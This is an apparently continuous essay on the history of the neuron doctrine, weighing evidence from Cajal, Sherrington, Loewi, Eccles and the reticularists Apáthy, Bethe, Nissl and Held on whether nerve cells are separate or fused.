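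Cajal also tried to explain why the cell body sits to one side. In fish, the ganglion cells lie along the route of the fibers, which have to wind around them. In mammals, the cell bodies have moved to the edge of the ganglion and the fibers run straight through the middle, which shortens the path. Delgado-García (2015), in *Cajal and the Conceptual Weakness of Neural Sciences*, describes the three "laws of economy" Cajal set out in 1899, under which nerve cells save time, material and space. That year Cajal also amended the law of dynamic polarization to say that impulses take the shortest path from where they enter to where the axon begins. These explanations are plausible, but he devised them after seeing the arrangements they explain.

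Cajal's revised law let impulses bypass the cell body, and Van Gehuchten complained that this gave up the physiological unity of the neuron. He overstated the loss, because a cell can act as a unit without sending every signal through its center. But the revision did make the law harder to refute. Any dendrite that conducted away from the cell body would have refuted the original, while only one that conducted away from the axon could refute the new version, and in doubtful cases Cajal decided which process was the axon.

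Some cells have no axon, so a law about conduction toward the axon does not apply to them. Cajal coined the name "amacrine" from Greek words for "without a long fiber", and he listed similar cells in the olfactory bulb and the outermost layer of the cortex. In 1893 he guessed that amacrine cells receive impulses from the brain and act on the ganglion cells, and perhaps on the bipolar cells too. If so, they must send impulses out through processes that are not axons.

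In his 1906 Nobel lecture, Ramón y Cajal nevertheless claimed that in twenty-five years he had "never met a single observed fact contrary to these assertions". By then the law read "towards the cell or axon", which covered the cases that had refuted the first version. The record is less impressive once we count that revision and the cells he had set aside.

### Later exceptions and the missing mechanism

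Physiologists have since found many exceptions. In many neurons, an impulse that starts near the beginning of the axon also spreads backward through the cell body into the dendrites. Some dendrites pass signals directly to other dendrites, for example in the olfactory bulb. Amacrine cells receive and send signals through the same processes. Cajal wanted a law "without exceptions", but what remains is a good rule for the main route through most neurons with a clear axon.

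The arrows also show where a signal goes but not what it does on arrival. Delgado-García points out that Cajal did not allow for inhibitory neurons, which make other cells less active. Many of these have short axons and sit beside the main pathways he drew. Inhibitory neurons include the star-shaped cells of the cerebellum, whose baskets had persuaded him that nerve cells only touch.

Cajal also did not know why impulses should go only one way. He suggested that they pass between cells by "a sort of induction", as one electrical coil affects another without touching it. Most junctions actually work by releasing a chemical. The philosophers of science Catherine Stinson and Jacqueline Sullivan conclude that the law was at best a sketch of how the mechanism might work, and at worst a description of the one-way flow it was supposed to explain. This is a reasonable verdict on the law as an account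 of mechanism. It is less fair to the 1899 version, in which Cajal also tried to explain why neurons have the shapes they do, because a biologist can show that a shape saves time without knowing how impulses cross from one cell to another.

### Whether the law is evidence for separate cells

Golgi said in his Nobel lecture that the law was not an essential part of the neuron doctrine. He said it expressed "one interpretation of nerve function" and did not exclude others. He was right that the doctrine did not logically require the law, because nerve cells could be entirely separate and still conduct in both directions.

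If the olfactory axons fused with the mitral dendrites inside the glomerulus, smell signals would still travel from the nose to the brain and pass from axon to dendrite on the way. Cajal's derivation therefore works equally well whether the cells are fused or separate. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under its rival, is close to 1, so the result should hardly change anyone's opinion about fusion. It does count against two of Golgi's other beliefs, that dendrites mainly provide nutrition and that axons reach other nerve cells through a network of axon branches.

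In his Nobel lecture, Cajal first described the free endings of nerve cells and then listed the direction of impulses among the physiological conclusions they "imply". He presented the law as a consequence of the anatomy, not as proof that cells are separate. Treating the law as further evidence for separate cells therefore means counting the evidence from the stained slides twice.

Cajal had shown only which way impulses normally go, not that they couldn't go back, so his evidence didn't require a gap between cells. A fused junction between two fibers that each conduct both ways should let impulses pass in either direction, but they would still go only one way if they always started at the same end, like water in a pipe without a valve. Even if something did stop impulses from going back, it need not be a gap. In 1902 the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, in another text on Classics in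 the History of Psychology, suggested that reflexes run only from sensory to motor paths because a motor cell has two kinds of process, which arise from it in different ways. That explanation works whether or not the cells are fused.

To test the law itself, an anatomist would have to identify the axon and dendrites by shape alone, in a place where nobody knew which way impulses traveled, and predict the direction before anyone measured it. Cajal came close in the cerebellum. In 1894 he did not know where its mossy fibers came from, but he could see that they ended in branches against the dendrites of granule cells. He inferred that they brought impulses in, that the granule cells passed these to the Purkinje cells, and that the Purkinje axons carried the result out. Delgado-García regards the arrows Cajal later drew for this circuit as correct. Someone guessing the direction of each of the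 three steps at random would get them all right one time in eight. An informed guesser would have had better odds, because Golgi had already traced the Purkinje axons out of the cerebellar gray matter. This is a modest success for the law, but it does not distinguish contact from fusion.

Testing whether nerve cells are separate requires a prediction that would come out differently if they formed a net. For example, an experimenter could stimulate the cut axon of a motor cell so that an impulse ran backward into the cell, then look for the impulse in the sensory fibers that end there. It should appear in those fibers if the cells are simply fused, but not if they only touch and the contact passes impulses one way. A negative result would rule out a net that carries impulses freely in any direction, but not a one-way junction of Wundt's kind.

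Nobody could do that experiment on a stained slice. Berlucchi argues that Cajal and Golgi paid too little attention to physiologists because they expected the microscope alone to explain how the nervous system works, and that this held the field back. The law supports his point, since Cajal could infer an impulse's usual direction from the shapes of cells but needed electrical measurements to find out whether it could also travel the other way.

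## Sherrington's synapse and the evidence from reflexes

Physiologists had done most of this experiment decades before the neuron doctrine was named. The posterior roots of the spinal nerves carry sensory fibers into the cord, and the anterior roots carry motor fibers out. Charles Bell in Britain, François Magendie in France and their followers cut an anterior root and stimulated the end still attached to the cord. They saw no reflex movement and no sign of sensation, although the same stimulus to a posterior root produces both.

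The result would mean little if motor fibers could only carry impulses outward, but later physiologists showed that they conduct both ways. Emil du Bois-Reymond showed this in fibers of the spinal roots, and Babuchin in the single large fiber that supplies the electric organ of a catfish. An impulse started in a cut motor root should therefore run back toward its motor cell. In a freely conducting net, it would have continued into the sensory fibers and made the animal move or feel something.

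Impulses can pass from sensory fibers to motor fibers in the spinal cord, but not back. Sherrington thought this was because of the junction between one nerve cell and the next. He could not see this junction any better than the anatomists could, so he inferred its properties from how reflexes behaved.

### Nerve trunks and reflex arcs

A reflex arc is the path from a sense organ, through at least two nerve cells, to a muscle or gland. Sherrington mostly studied the hind legs of dogs whose spinal cords he had cut so that the brain could not affect the legs' movements. In the flexion reflex, the dog pulls up its leg when something hurts the foot. In the scratch reflex, it scratches with a hind leg when someone rubs or tickles the skin behind its shoulder.

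In 1906 Sherrington listed eleven ways in which conduction through a reflex arc differs from conduction along a nerve trunk, which is a bundle of fibers outside the brain and spinal cord. The main ones were these:

| Property | Nerve trunk | Reflex arc |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Only the time the impulse takes to travel | Longer, especially after a weak stimulus |
| Direction | Both ways | One way |
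| Summation | Repeating a shock that is too weak has practically no effect | Weak shocks add up until the reflex appears |
| After-discharge | The leg muscle usually relaxes within 150 milliseconds of the last shock to its nerve | The same muscle often stays contracted for 5 seconds |
| Rhythm | Impulses follow the rhythm of the shocks | The muscle contracts in a rhythm of its own, about 7 to 12 times a second |
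| Fatigue | Hardly any | Marked |
| Inhibition | Nothing comparable | One stimulus can stop the response to another |
| Oxygen and drugs | Less sensitive to a lack of oxygen and to anesthetics | Much more sensitive |

Summation was especially clear in the scratch reflex. A single electric shock did not produce the reflex, however strong it was. In one of Sherrington's records, double shocks came 11.3 times a second, and the dog's leg began to move only at the fortieth, about three and a half seconds after the first. Each shock must have left some change in the spinal cord that outlasted the shock itself, and Sherrington found that a single shock could still add to the effect of one delivered 1.4 seconds later. A nerve fiber, by contrast, is ready to conduct again within about a thousandth of a second.

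Inhibition was harder to reconcile with a simple net. When a dog bends its leg, the muscles that would straighten it relax. Invertebrates have nerves that relax muscles directly, but Sherrington looked for such nerves in mammals without success, as Callister, Schaefer and colleagues recount in *Pioneers in CNS inhibition*. The inhibition therefore probably took place in the spinal cord. In a net that passed on every impulse, stimulating another sensory nerve should make the straightening muscles more active, but here it made them less active.

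### Calculating the delay

Sherrington estimated how long the flexion reflex would take if impulses crossed the whole arc at the speed they travel along a nerve. He put the length of the arc at two-thirds of a meter. Impulses in a frog's nerve travel about 30 meters a second, so the journey would take about 22 milliseconds. He allowed another 5 milliseconds for the muscle to start contracting, which made 27 in all.

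With ordinary stimuli, the leg usually took 60 to 120 milliseconds to move. Subtracting 27 milliseconds leaves 33 to 93 milliseconds that travel along the nerves cannot explain.

But the estimated speed was too low. With strong stimuli the reflex took as little as 22 milliseconds, less than Sherrington had calculated for an arc with no extra delay. Subtracting 5 milliseconds for the muscle leaves 17 for the impulses to travel, so they must have moved at 39 meters a second or more. Hermann von Helmholtz had found that warm-blooded animals' nerves conduct faster than frogs' nerves. At the corrected speed the impulses spend less time traveling, so the unexplained delay after a mild stimulus is longer.

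Sherrington put more weight on how the delay varied. The delay in a reflex depends on the strength of the stimulus, although the speed of an impulse along a nerve does not noticeably change with it. Slow motor nerves also could not explain why the scratch reflex took longer than the flexion reflex, since both use the same motor nerves over a similar distance. The scratch reflex usually took 140 to 500 milliseconds, and once took more than three and a half seconds.

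Most of the delay in the flexion reflex arises because the impulse passes through several nerve cells in a row and because, after a weak stimulus, it takes time for enough impulses to add up. Crossing a single junction takes less than a millisecond in the mammalian spinal cord. The knee jerk, whose path has only one junction between nerve cells, is so quick that in the early 1890s most physiologists did not believe it was a reflex. Callister and colleagues credit Sherrington with proving in 1893 that it was.

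He also tested one explanation of the delay. Several anatomists, including Cajal, had suggested that nerve cells might move like amoebas to make contact with one another. If the delay were the time they needed to close a gap, a reflex already under way should respond to a stronger stimulus much faster than a resting one. Sherrington started a flexion reflex with a moderate stimulus and then suddenly increased it. Over 30 trials, the first movement began an average of 48 milliseconds after the stimulus, and the added movement began 38 milliseconds after the increase. A strong stimulus to a resting arc produced movement faster than either. He reasonably concluded that the cells at rest were already in position to pass impulses on, and that the delay came from passing the impulse on.

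### Why the junction

The delay arose wherever impulses passed through gray matter, so Sherrington asked which part of it was responsible. Besides the junctions, gray matter contains supporting cells called neuroglia, the bodies of nerve cells, and the fine branches of those cells.

Neuroglia also occurs in white matter, where conduction is ordinary, and nobody had good evidence that it conducted impulses. The cell bodies were a more serious possibility. Sherrington could test this possibility in the spinal ganglia, which contain the bodies of sensory cells but no junctions between nerve cells. Sigmund Exner, and later Moore and Reynolds, had found no delay as impulses passed through these ganglia, although Wundt and others had reported one. Nicotine also had little effect there, but it blocked conduction in the sympathetic ganglia, where one nerve cell acts on another. This comparison is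 useful because it separates cell bodies from junctions, which usually occur together in gray matter.

Sherrington dismissed the fine branches more quickly. He argued that they are nerve fibers too, continuous with the fibers outside, and that it was hard to believe they conducted so differently just because they were thinner. This was the weakest step in his argument, because thin fibers do conduct more slowly than thick ones. He later conceded that slow conduction in the branches might conceivably account for the delay.

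Sherrington had better support from the junction between nerve and muscle, where physiologists generally accepted that a surface separates the two cells. Conduction there showed several of a reflex arc's peculiarities, usually in a milder form, and the junction has no nerve cell body to cause them.

Decades earlier, physiologists had found that a poison could stop conduction at this junction. *Rise of neurone sciences in the 20th century* (Barbara, 2011) describes how Claude Bernard gave animals curare, an arrow poison from South America. Stimulating a nerve then no longer made its muscle contract, but stimulating the muscle directly still did. Bernard thought the poison killed the nerve, but his younger colleague Alfred Vulpian pointed out that the nerve still carried its normal electrical change. Since the nerve and the muscle both worked, curare had to be blocking communication between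 them.

The curare and nicotine experiments show that the place where one cell acts on another has special properties, but not that the cells are separate there, since a poison could also act on a special patch of continuous substance.

### Naming the synapse

Sherrington named the junction in 1897, nine years before he published his list. He was writing about the nervous system for a new edition of Michael Foster's *Textbook of Physiology* and wanted a word for the place where one nerve cell meets another. "So far as our present knowledge goes", he wrote, the tip of an axon branch seems to be merely in contact with the next cell, and such a connection "might be called a 'synapsis'" (quoted in Bennett, 1999, *The early history of the synapse*).

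Sherrington recalled forty years later that he had first suggested "syndesm", from the Greek for a bond. Foster consulted Arthur Verrall, a classical scholar at Cambridge, who preferred "synapse" because it made a better adjective. Sherrington had also considered "junction" but told his colleague Schäfer that it suggested a passive union. He thought "synapse" was closer to the way one wrestler catches hold of another. The word therefore implied that something happens at the contact, though Sherrington did not yet know what.

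In 1906 Sherrington suggested that a "surface of separation" between two cells might slow diffusion, restrict the movement of ions (electrically charged particles), or let charge build up on one side. If it let certain ions through more easily in one direction, impulses might cross it in only one direction. He compared this to the wall of the intestine, which lets salt through more easily one way. An impulse crossing such a surface would plausibly behave differently from one in an unbroken fiber.

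All of this depended on there being a surface of separation between nerve cells. Sherrington wrote that its existence was a structural question, on which the study of tissues "might be competent to give valuable information". He accepted reports by Apáthy, Bethe and others that many invertebrate nerve cells are continuous with one another. For vertebrates, he thought the anatomical evidence on the whole favored a surface, and he added that degeneration after injury stops at the boundary between neurons. He therefore concluded that such a surface was likely, at least in the reflex arcs of the spinal cord.

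Bennett therefore argues that Sherrington's case for a discontinuity rested mostly on the degeneration experiments. This fits how Sherrington argued, since he took the separation of the cells mainly from anatomists and used it to explain the peculiarities of reflexes. The explanation worked well, which gave some support to the idea that the cells were separate, but he did not offer the reflexes as proof. Burke (2007), in *Sir Charles Sherrington's the integrative action of the nervous system*, goes too far in claiming that the 1906 book settled the dispute for mammals in favor of the neuron doctrine.

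### A valve in a continuous net

A supporter of the net could accept everything in Sherrington's list by assuming the net contained valves. Johannes Gad had suggested in 1884 that the dendrites of a motor cell conduct only toward its axon. The valve would then lie inside the cell, and the cell could still be fused with its neighbors.

Sherrington thought the valve might lie at the synapse instead, but in 1906 he could not show this. He could only point out that nerve fibers conduct both ways, so it would be odd if dendrites did not.

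If the net's valve is a membrane right across the path, the substance on one side is no longer continuous with the substance on the other. A net with such a membrane wherever two cells meet would be what the neuron doctrine describes. The rival theory therefore needs a valve that lets impulses through in only one direction without a barrier.

The shape of the fibers could explain summation without any gap. An impulse often fails where a thin fiber suddenly widens, because the small current from the thin part has to excite a much larger area of membrane. An impulse going from the wide part to the thin part does not have this problem. If the thin tips of sensory fibers were fused with the large body of a motor cell, one sensory impulse might be too weak to excite the motor cell, while several arriving together could succeed.

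But such a valve would work in the wrong direction. An impulse in the large motor cell should pass easily into the thin sensory fibers, but the experiments on the spinal roots indicate that it doesn't. A simple fused junction therefore explains one of the main items on Sherrington's list but contradicts another. A supporter of the net would have to assume that some further, unknown property blocks backward impulses.

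Physiologists soon explained several of the other items on Sherrington's list without a special process. Bennett reports that Keith Lucas and Edgar Adrian credibly explained how an ordinary nerve impulse could cross a membrane in its path. Their accounts even covered inhibition. This work weakened Sherrington's list as evidence against a nerve net, although Lucas and Adrian were not defending one. If ordinary conduction can produce these effects where it meets an obstacle, a stretch of continuous fiber that conducts badly might produce them too.

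The list is therefore weak evidence against a net with special regions wherever one cell meets another, since we would expect delay, summation and fatigue from either that net or separate cells. But such a net is less plausible from the start, because its supporters have to add the special regions to fit the results.

Sherrington also compared dogs with jellyfish. Romanes had cut the bell of a jellyfish into a long spiral strip and found that a contraction could travel along it in either direction. Bethe reported that neurofibrils in the jellyfish's nerve net pass from cell to cell without a break. Sherrington noted that conduction went both ways where the cells seemed continuous and one way where they seemed separate, and suggested that the two facts were connected.

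This would have been better evidence than the list alone, because it compared animals that supposedly had a continuous net with animals that did not. But the comparison depended on Bethe's account of the anatomy, which conflicted with Schäfer's earlier finding that jellyfish nerve fibers are separate. If Schäfer was right, separate cells can also conduct in both directions, and the comparison can't show whether nerves are continuous.

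### A chemical from a frog's heart

In 1921 the pharmacologist Otto Loewi showed that a nerve can act on another cell without being physically continuous with it. He slowed an isolated frog's heart by stimulating its nerve, then collected fluid from that heart and applied it to a second isolated heart, which also slowed. Barbara calls the nerve the sympathetic, but the nerve that slows the heart is the vagus.

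Loewi inferred that the nerve had released a chemical into the fluid. He and the English physiologist Henry Dale later identified it as acetylcholine. Dale had already been considering chemical transmission because drugs such as nicotine could stop impulses from passing from one nerve fiber to another in a ganglion, which suggested a chemical step that a foreign molecule could block.

The second heart was connected to the stimulated nerve only by the fluid, so whatever slowed it had traveled through the fluid. Supporters of the net could no longer say that a nerve must be continuous with a cell to affect it. Chemical transmission also gives a simple reason why impulses pass in only one direction. If only the nerve ending releases the chemical and only the next cell responds to it, an impulse in the next cell cannot pass back to the nerve.

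However, Loewi's experiment was on nerve and heart muscle, and physiologists already accepted that nerves and muscles are separate. It showed that nerve cells could affect one another through a chemical, but not that they do so in the spinal cord. Speed was also a concern, because a heart can take seconds to slow down, while the junction in the knee jerk passes a signal on in less than a thousandth of that time.

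For this reason some physiologists thought that nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord affected one another by electric currents. One of them, John Eccles, had trained with Sherrington. He accepted that nerve cells are separate but disagreed with Dale about how a signal crosses between them. So by the 1930s and 1940s, both sides of the main physiological argument over the synapse accepted the neuron doctrine.

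### Electrodes inside motor cells

To find out how the signal crosses the synapse, Eccles needed to measure what happened inside the receiving cell. Stuart and Brownstone (2011), in *The beginning of intracellular recording in spinal neurons*, credit two groups with the first recordings of impulses from inside nerve cells in the vertebrate brain or spinal cord. Lawrence Brock, John Coombs and Eccles worked in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1951 and 1952, and Walter Woodbury and Harry Patton did similar work in Seattle in 1952.

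Both groups pushed fine glass tubes into the spinal cords of cats to serve as electrodes. *Electrical Activity of Single Spinal Cord Elements*, the report from Seattle, describes tubes filled with potassium chloride solution, with tips less than 0.5 micrometers wide. The experimenters advanced the tube slowly until it suddenly recorded a steady negative potential of 40 to 100 millivolts, which meant the tip had entered a cell. They could then stimulate the sensory fibers leading to the cell or the motor root leading away from it, and compare the effects.

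The electrode's tip was up to 25 times as wide as the gap between nerve cells, but this did not matter because the electrode only had to stay inside one cell and measure the voltage there.

Stimulating the motor root sent an impulse backward into the cell, as in the old experiments on the roots. Coombs, Curtis and Eccles (1957) reported in *The Interpretation of Spike Potentials of Motoneurones* that the impulse always arrived in two steps. The electrode first recorded a small spike of 30 to 40 millivolts and then, after a slight delay, a large one of 80 to 100.

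Bell, Magendie and their followers knew that a backward impulse had no visible effect on the animal, but not how far it traveled. If it died out in the motor axon, its failure to reach the sensory fibers would not be evidence about the junction. The recordings showed that it does enter the motor cell, so the block lies further on, either at the junction, where Sherrington had placed it, or in the dendrites, where Gad had.

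The two steps also support one of the objections to Sherrington. The impulse pauses between the small spike and the large one while still inside a single cell, so a delay in conduction alone does not show that an impulse has crossed between cells.

Impulses that arrived through sensory fibers instead made the inside of the motor cell slightly less negative, and the cell fired only if this change was large enough. That explained why weak stimuli add up. But currents leaking through a fused junction could have produced the same effect, so the effect was poor evidence for a gap.

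The inhibitory response was more revealing. When Brock, Coombs and Eccles stimulated sensory fibers that inhibit a motor cell, the inside of the cell became more negative. Eccles's electrical theory had predicted the opposite, so he gave it up. The result also counts against a fused junction. An impulse makes the inside of a fiber less negative, so if it spread into the motor cell through an open bridge, it should make that cell less negative too. The motor cell must instead have produced its own response to something the incoming fibers did, as we would expect if those fibers release a chemical.

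These recordings are the best physiological evidence that the two cells are electrically distinct at such a junction. They were weaker evidence about structure, because a thread of living substance could still join the cells if it carried too little current to affect the recording. They also do not apply to every synapse. Agnati, Guidolin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Structure and Function*, note that signals can cross between nerve cells chemically, electrically or both at once. Eccles's discovery about inhibition in a cat's motor cells cannot show which of these happens elsewhere in the brain.

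## The evidence for continuity

From 1897, supporters of continuity used several methods of their own and reported threads that ran from cell to cell, a reflex that survived the loss of cell bodies, and boundaries that disappeared as animals matured. Golgi said in his Nobel lecture that the neuron doctrine was "going out of favour", although he granted that most specialists still held it. Eduardo García Solá, a pathologist and rector of the University of Granada, wrote of the "decadence of the neuron".

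Cajal answered García Solá in July 1907, in an article translated in *The Renaissance of the Neuron Doctrine* (Partsalis, Blazquez and Triarhou, 2013). He argued that the doctrine had revived over the previous three years. He admitted that until 1903 most publications on how nerves grow and regrow had opposed it. Since then, he said, several opponents had changed their minds, including Anton Dohrn, who gave up the catenary theory. If Cajal's account is fair, the shift in opinion that Golgi had noticed was real but had already begun to reverse.

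### Threads between cells in worms

In 1897 the Hungarian zoologist István Apáthy published a study of neurofibrils in earthworms and leeches, whose nervous systems he had stained with gold chloride. He reported that neurofibrils passed from one cell into another and also formed a diffuse network. If he was right, the cells were continuous, because a single neurofibril lay partly in one cell and partly in the next.

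Apáthy also assumed that the neurofibrils were the part of the cell that carries impulses. In *Apathy's Lehre von den leitenden Nervenelementen*, a long report from 1898, Garbowski remarked that Apáthy's paper never discussed whether this was true, and that countless other histologists shared the assumption. Apáthy protested in *Bemerkungen zu Garbowski's Darstellung meiner Lehre von den leitenden Nervenelementen* that he could not recognize his own work in the report. But he had called the neurofibrils "the conducting element of the nervous system" in the title of his paper.

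Golgi said that Apáthy's result ought to destroy the neuron theory and confirm that a diffuse network exists. Yet he refused to use it, because Apáthy had worked on invertebrates, mainly worms, and nothing in the preparations justified applying the result to vertebrates. His refusal deserves some weight because the evidence supported his own side. The same caution applies to the use of Retzius's slides of worms and crustaceans by supporters of the neuron theory.

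Apáthy and Retzius also disagreed about worms. Retzius's methylene blue had shown branches that touched without joining, while Apáthy's gold stained the threads inside the cells. A stain like Apáthy's makes a thread easy to follow but shows the edge of the surrounding cell poorly, so two threads that meet end to end at a boundary can look like one thread passing through it.

*Progress in Medicine* reported in 1899 that Barker doubted Apáthy's conclusions and thought many of his findings only looked new because Apáthy had not discussed earlier work. This was no reason to think those findings false. Barker's better point was that the neuron doctrine could still hold for humans even if Apáthy was right about worms.

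### Bethe's net and the reduced silver stain

The German physiologist Albrecht Bethe extended the argument to vertebrates in 1898. According to Cajal's summary, Bethe and Apáthy held that neurofibrils alone conduct impulses and that the rest of the cell only feeds them. In their view, the neurofibrils run separately through the cell body, often entering at one dendrite and leaving at another, so the body is merely a place where they cross. In Bethe's account, they also connect with a fine net on the cell's surface, whose outer side joins the endings of other cells' axons. An impulse could therefore travel from cell to cell along unbroken threads.

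Cajal answered with the silver stain he introduced in 1903. He soaked tissue in silver nitrate and then in a chemical similar to a photographic developer, which left dark silver on the neurofibrils. Unlike earlier neurofibril stains, it worked reliably, even on young animals and thick slices. In his Nobel lecture, he reported that the neurofibrils of vertebrates form one continuous network inside each cell, made of thick threads joined by thin, pale ones. He thought Bethe had missed the thin threads and so mistaken the thick ones for separate wires.

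The stain also gave Cajal two arguments against the idea that only neurofibrils conduct. At the ends of motor nerves, they often form closed loops, so an impulse confined to them would turn back without reaching the muscle. Neurofibrils also change with the animal's condition, which makes them poor candidates for fixed wiring. In a hibernating lizard, the neurofibrils of large motor cells clump into thick cords, and Cajal found similar changes in a 15-day-old rabbit that he had kept at 10°C for six hours. He later concluded, correctly, that neurofibrils are an internal skeleton that supports the cell and does not carry its impulses.

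The inner network was less certain. Golgi quoted Jäderholm, who thought such networks were artifacts that appear when the neurofibrils stick together. Jäderholm found this most often with Donaggio's method, less often with Cajal's and very rarely with Bethe's. If Cajal objected that Bethe's stain had missed the thin threads, Bethe could therefore reply that Cajal's stain had created them.

Bethe lent Cajal his original slides, so Cajal could check the net on the cell's surface more directly. He found that Bethe's method had not colored the axon endings, so Bethe had never seen what he thought the net was joined to. With better lenses, Cajal also found that the net lay over the neurofibrils inside the cell without connecting to them. Cajal was hardly a neutral judge, but Golgi also denied that the net was nervous tissue. Golgi described it as a sheath, perhaps related to the supporting cells,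 and complained that people confused it with his own diffuse network. Both men were right that it was not nervous tissue. The net, now called the perineuronal net, consists of material outside the cells.

### "Never" finding a fusion

In 1906 Cajal said he had searched for fusions with at least five neurofibril stains, including Bethe's and his own, but had "never succeeded in finding any definite ones", meaning any as clear and sharp as the free endings. He added that if any were real, they must be accidents or deformities.

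This is strong evidence against Apáthy's and Bethe's theories as applied to vertebrates, because if neurofibrils regularly crossed between cells, stains that color them should have shown it. It is much weaker evidence that the cells were separate. The silver colored the neurofibrils inside an axon, and these can stop before the axon does. Two cells whose softer substance had fused would therefore look the same in Cajal's slides as two cells that only touched.

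Cajal's standard was also harder for fusions to meet than for free endings. A free ending can be a ring more than a micrometer wide, while a bridge between cells might be too thin for a light microscope to show. If Cajal accepted only fusions that looked as clear as endings, he would have rejected most of the fusions he was likely to see. He also made his claim hard to refute by calling any exception a deformity.

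### The crab without cell bodies

Bethe's best-known experiment tested whether a reflex needs the bodies of nerve cells. He chose the shore crab because its nervous system is varied but not too complicated. In *Das Nervensystem von Carcinus Maenas*, he first mapped the crab's nerve cells. He opened the shell over the heart and dripped in methylene blue, which the heart pumped around the body. After about 15 minutes, when the crab had nearly stopped reacting, he exposed the brain and nerve cord to the air for one or two hours to let the color develop.

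He found most of the cord's cell bodies at its sides, in the spaces between the ganglia. The branches of the nerve cells met elsewhere, in tangles called neuropil, so he could remove cell bodies and leave the neuropil connected to its nerves. When he did, a reflex persisted.

Bethe therefore argued that the cell body is not the center of nervous activity, and called the opposite belief "only a morphological speculation". His experiment was a good one, and it is evidence against the view that every impulse must pass through a cell body. But Cajal had already dropped that requirement in 1897, when he revised the law of dynamic polarization. In the crab's motor cells, one process leads from the cell body, and the branches in the neuropil grow from that process, so an impulse can go from these branches into the axon without passing through the cell body.

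The result also didn't show that nerve cells can do without their cell bodies for long. Cut nerve fibers in Waller's frogs looked normal for two or three days, so if the neuron doctrine is right, we should expect a reflex to survive briefly after the operation.

Most importantly, the experiment did not test whether the branches in the neuropil were fused, because an impulse could cross between them whether or not they were. Bethe's methylene blue drawings show individual cells, which he called neurons, each with its own set of branches. He wrote that sensory fibers enter the nerve cord without any directly visible connection to cells there. He based his case for continuity on the neurofibrils, which he left for the second part of the work.

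### Nissl's gray substance

The German psychiatrist Franz Nissl, who invented the stain for cell bodies that anatomists used to trace injured neurons, also opposed the neuron doctrine. Schröder reviewed Nissl's 1898 article on nerve cells and gray matter together with papers by Apáthy and Bethe, so readers already had reason to see the three as allies. Nissl's 1903 book, *Die Neuronenlehre und ihre Anhänger*, attacked the doctrine and its followers.

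Nissl's stain colors cell bodies and leaves much of the space between them blank. Nissl believed that this space contained a distinct nervous substance, which he called the central gray. Golgi complained that Nissl could define it only as everything between the nerve cells and the ends of the myelinated fibers. He also objected that Nissl dismissed the side branches of axons that the black reaction had revealed, and denied that a nerve network existed before he was in a position to check.

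Golgi's criticism is convincing, even though he was defending his own stain and network. The black reaction showed that axon branches and dendrites run through the space that Nissl's stain left blank. It colored too few cells to show that axons and dendrites filled the space, so Nissl could still claim that something else was there. But he was guessing, because his stain could not show any such substance. Electron microscopists later found the space packed with axons, dendrites and the processes of supporting cells.

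### Boundaries that disappeared with age

Hans Held of Leipzig posed a more serious problem for Cajal, because he accepted much of what Cajal had seen. Held was a skilled observer. *The Concept of Neuroglia* credits him with first describing the calyx of Held, the largest synapse in the vertebrate nervous system.

In embryos and young animals, Held could always see a line between an axon's ending and the next cell, because it bent light more strongly than the substance on either side. In adults he could no longer find the line, and he concluded that the cells had fused. This directly challenged Cajal's use of young tissue.

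According to *Progress in Medicine*, Held could tell the two cells apart even in adults by how small particles were distributed in them. The column counted his discoveries as confirming the neuron doctrine, but they confirm only the claim that each neuron begins as a separate cell. The different distributions are some evidence that the cells' contents did not mix freely, though connected cells could also differ in this way.

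The missing line was weak evidence too, because the gap between adult nerve cells is too narrow for a light microscope to resolve. If fused cells always lacked a visible line and separate adult cells lacked one nine times out of ten, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's opinion. Held could have argued for a higher ratio, since separate cells in young animals did show a line, but he would have had to rule out the possibility that the line faded because the tissue changed as it matured.

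Held later looked for fusion in the swellings at the ends of axons, where he believed neurofibrils passed into the cell underneath. Emil Holmgren and Max Wolff reported similar connections. Cajal called these "accidental images" and complained that his opponents had misread the results of his own silver stain.

### The later reticularists

In 1907 Cajal predicted that Held's version of the reticular theory would replace Bethe's and that the argument would go on. He suggested that young researchers attacked the neuron doctrine because they wanted to be famous. But he also said he would change sides if someone showed him one clear and constant fact in favor of the net, even one no bigger than a mustard seed.

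The dispute continued after 1908, when Partsalis and colleagues say Cajal effectively ended the new reticularist campaign with a long reply to Apáthy. Stahnisch (2016), in *From 'Nerve Fiber Regeneration' to 'Functional Changes' in the Human Brain*, describes Bethe as one of the most significant reticularists of the 1920s and 1930s. Bethe was by then a professor in Frankfurt and edited a leading physiology journal.

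Bethe now believed in continuity mainly because he thought an electrical impulse could pass through the nervous system only along unbroken structures. After Loewi's experiment on frogs' hearts in 1921, he could no longer treat continuity as necessary.

Bethe also crossed the sciatic nerves of dogs, so that the nerves regrew to the wrong places. Within several months to a year and a half, the dogs learned to walk almost normally again. He reasonably concluded that the connections in the nervous system cannot be completely fixed. The dogs' recovery fits Golgi's belief that nerve cells act in groups, but it does not favor a net over separate cells, because separate cells could also change how they affect one another.

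Cajal's last major reply, *¿Neuronismo o Reticularismo?*, appeared in 1933, the year before he died. DeFelipe describes it as Cajal's own summary of his contributions to the neuron doctrine. The English translation is subtitled "objective evidence of the anatomical unity of nerve cells". Cajal had a great deal of evidence, but he still could not rule out a connection too thin for a light microscope to show.

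### Why the agreement misled

The supporters of continuity agreed that the neuron doctrine was wrong, but they disagreed about what joined the cells.

| Supporter | What joined the nerve cells |
|---|---|
| Golgi | Axon branches, in a network throughout the gray matter |
| Dogiel | A mesh of dendrites |
| Apáthy | Neurofibrils that pass between cells and form a diffuse network |
| Bethe | Neurofibrils, by way of a net on the surface of each cell |
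| Nissl | A separate gray substance between cells and fibers |
| Held | Fused cell substance, and later neurofibrils, where an axon ends on another cell |

Cajal counted "six or eight contradictory hypotheses" among his opponents, and their disagreement was one of his best arguments. If several methods had detected the same real net, their users should have described roughly the same thing in the same place. Some variety is understandable, since a worm may differ from a dog and each stain colors something different. But Golgi denied that Bethe's surface net was nervous tissue, and Nissl rejected Golgi's network, so their findings could not simply be added together.

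The observations that did bear on fusion also shared a weakness, because the microscope's blur could make separate cells look joined whichever stain the observer used. Apáthy, Bethe and Held each saw something continue without a visible break where two cells met. Suppose each report alone was three times as probable if the cells were fused as if they were separate. If the reports could go wrong only for unrelated reasons, all three together would be 27 times as probable if the cells were fused. But if the same blur could produce all three, together they would support fusion little more than a single report would.

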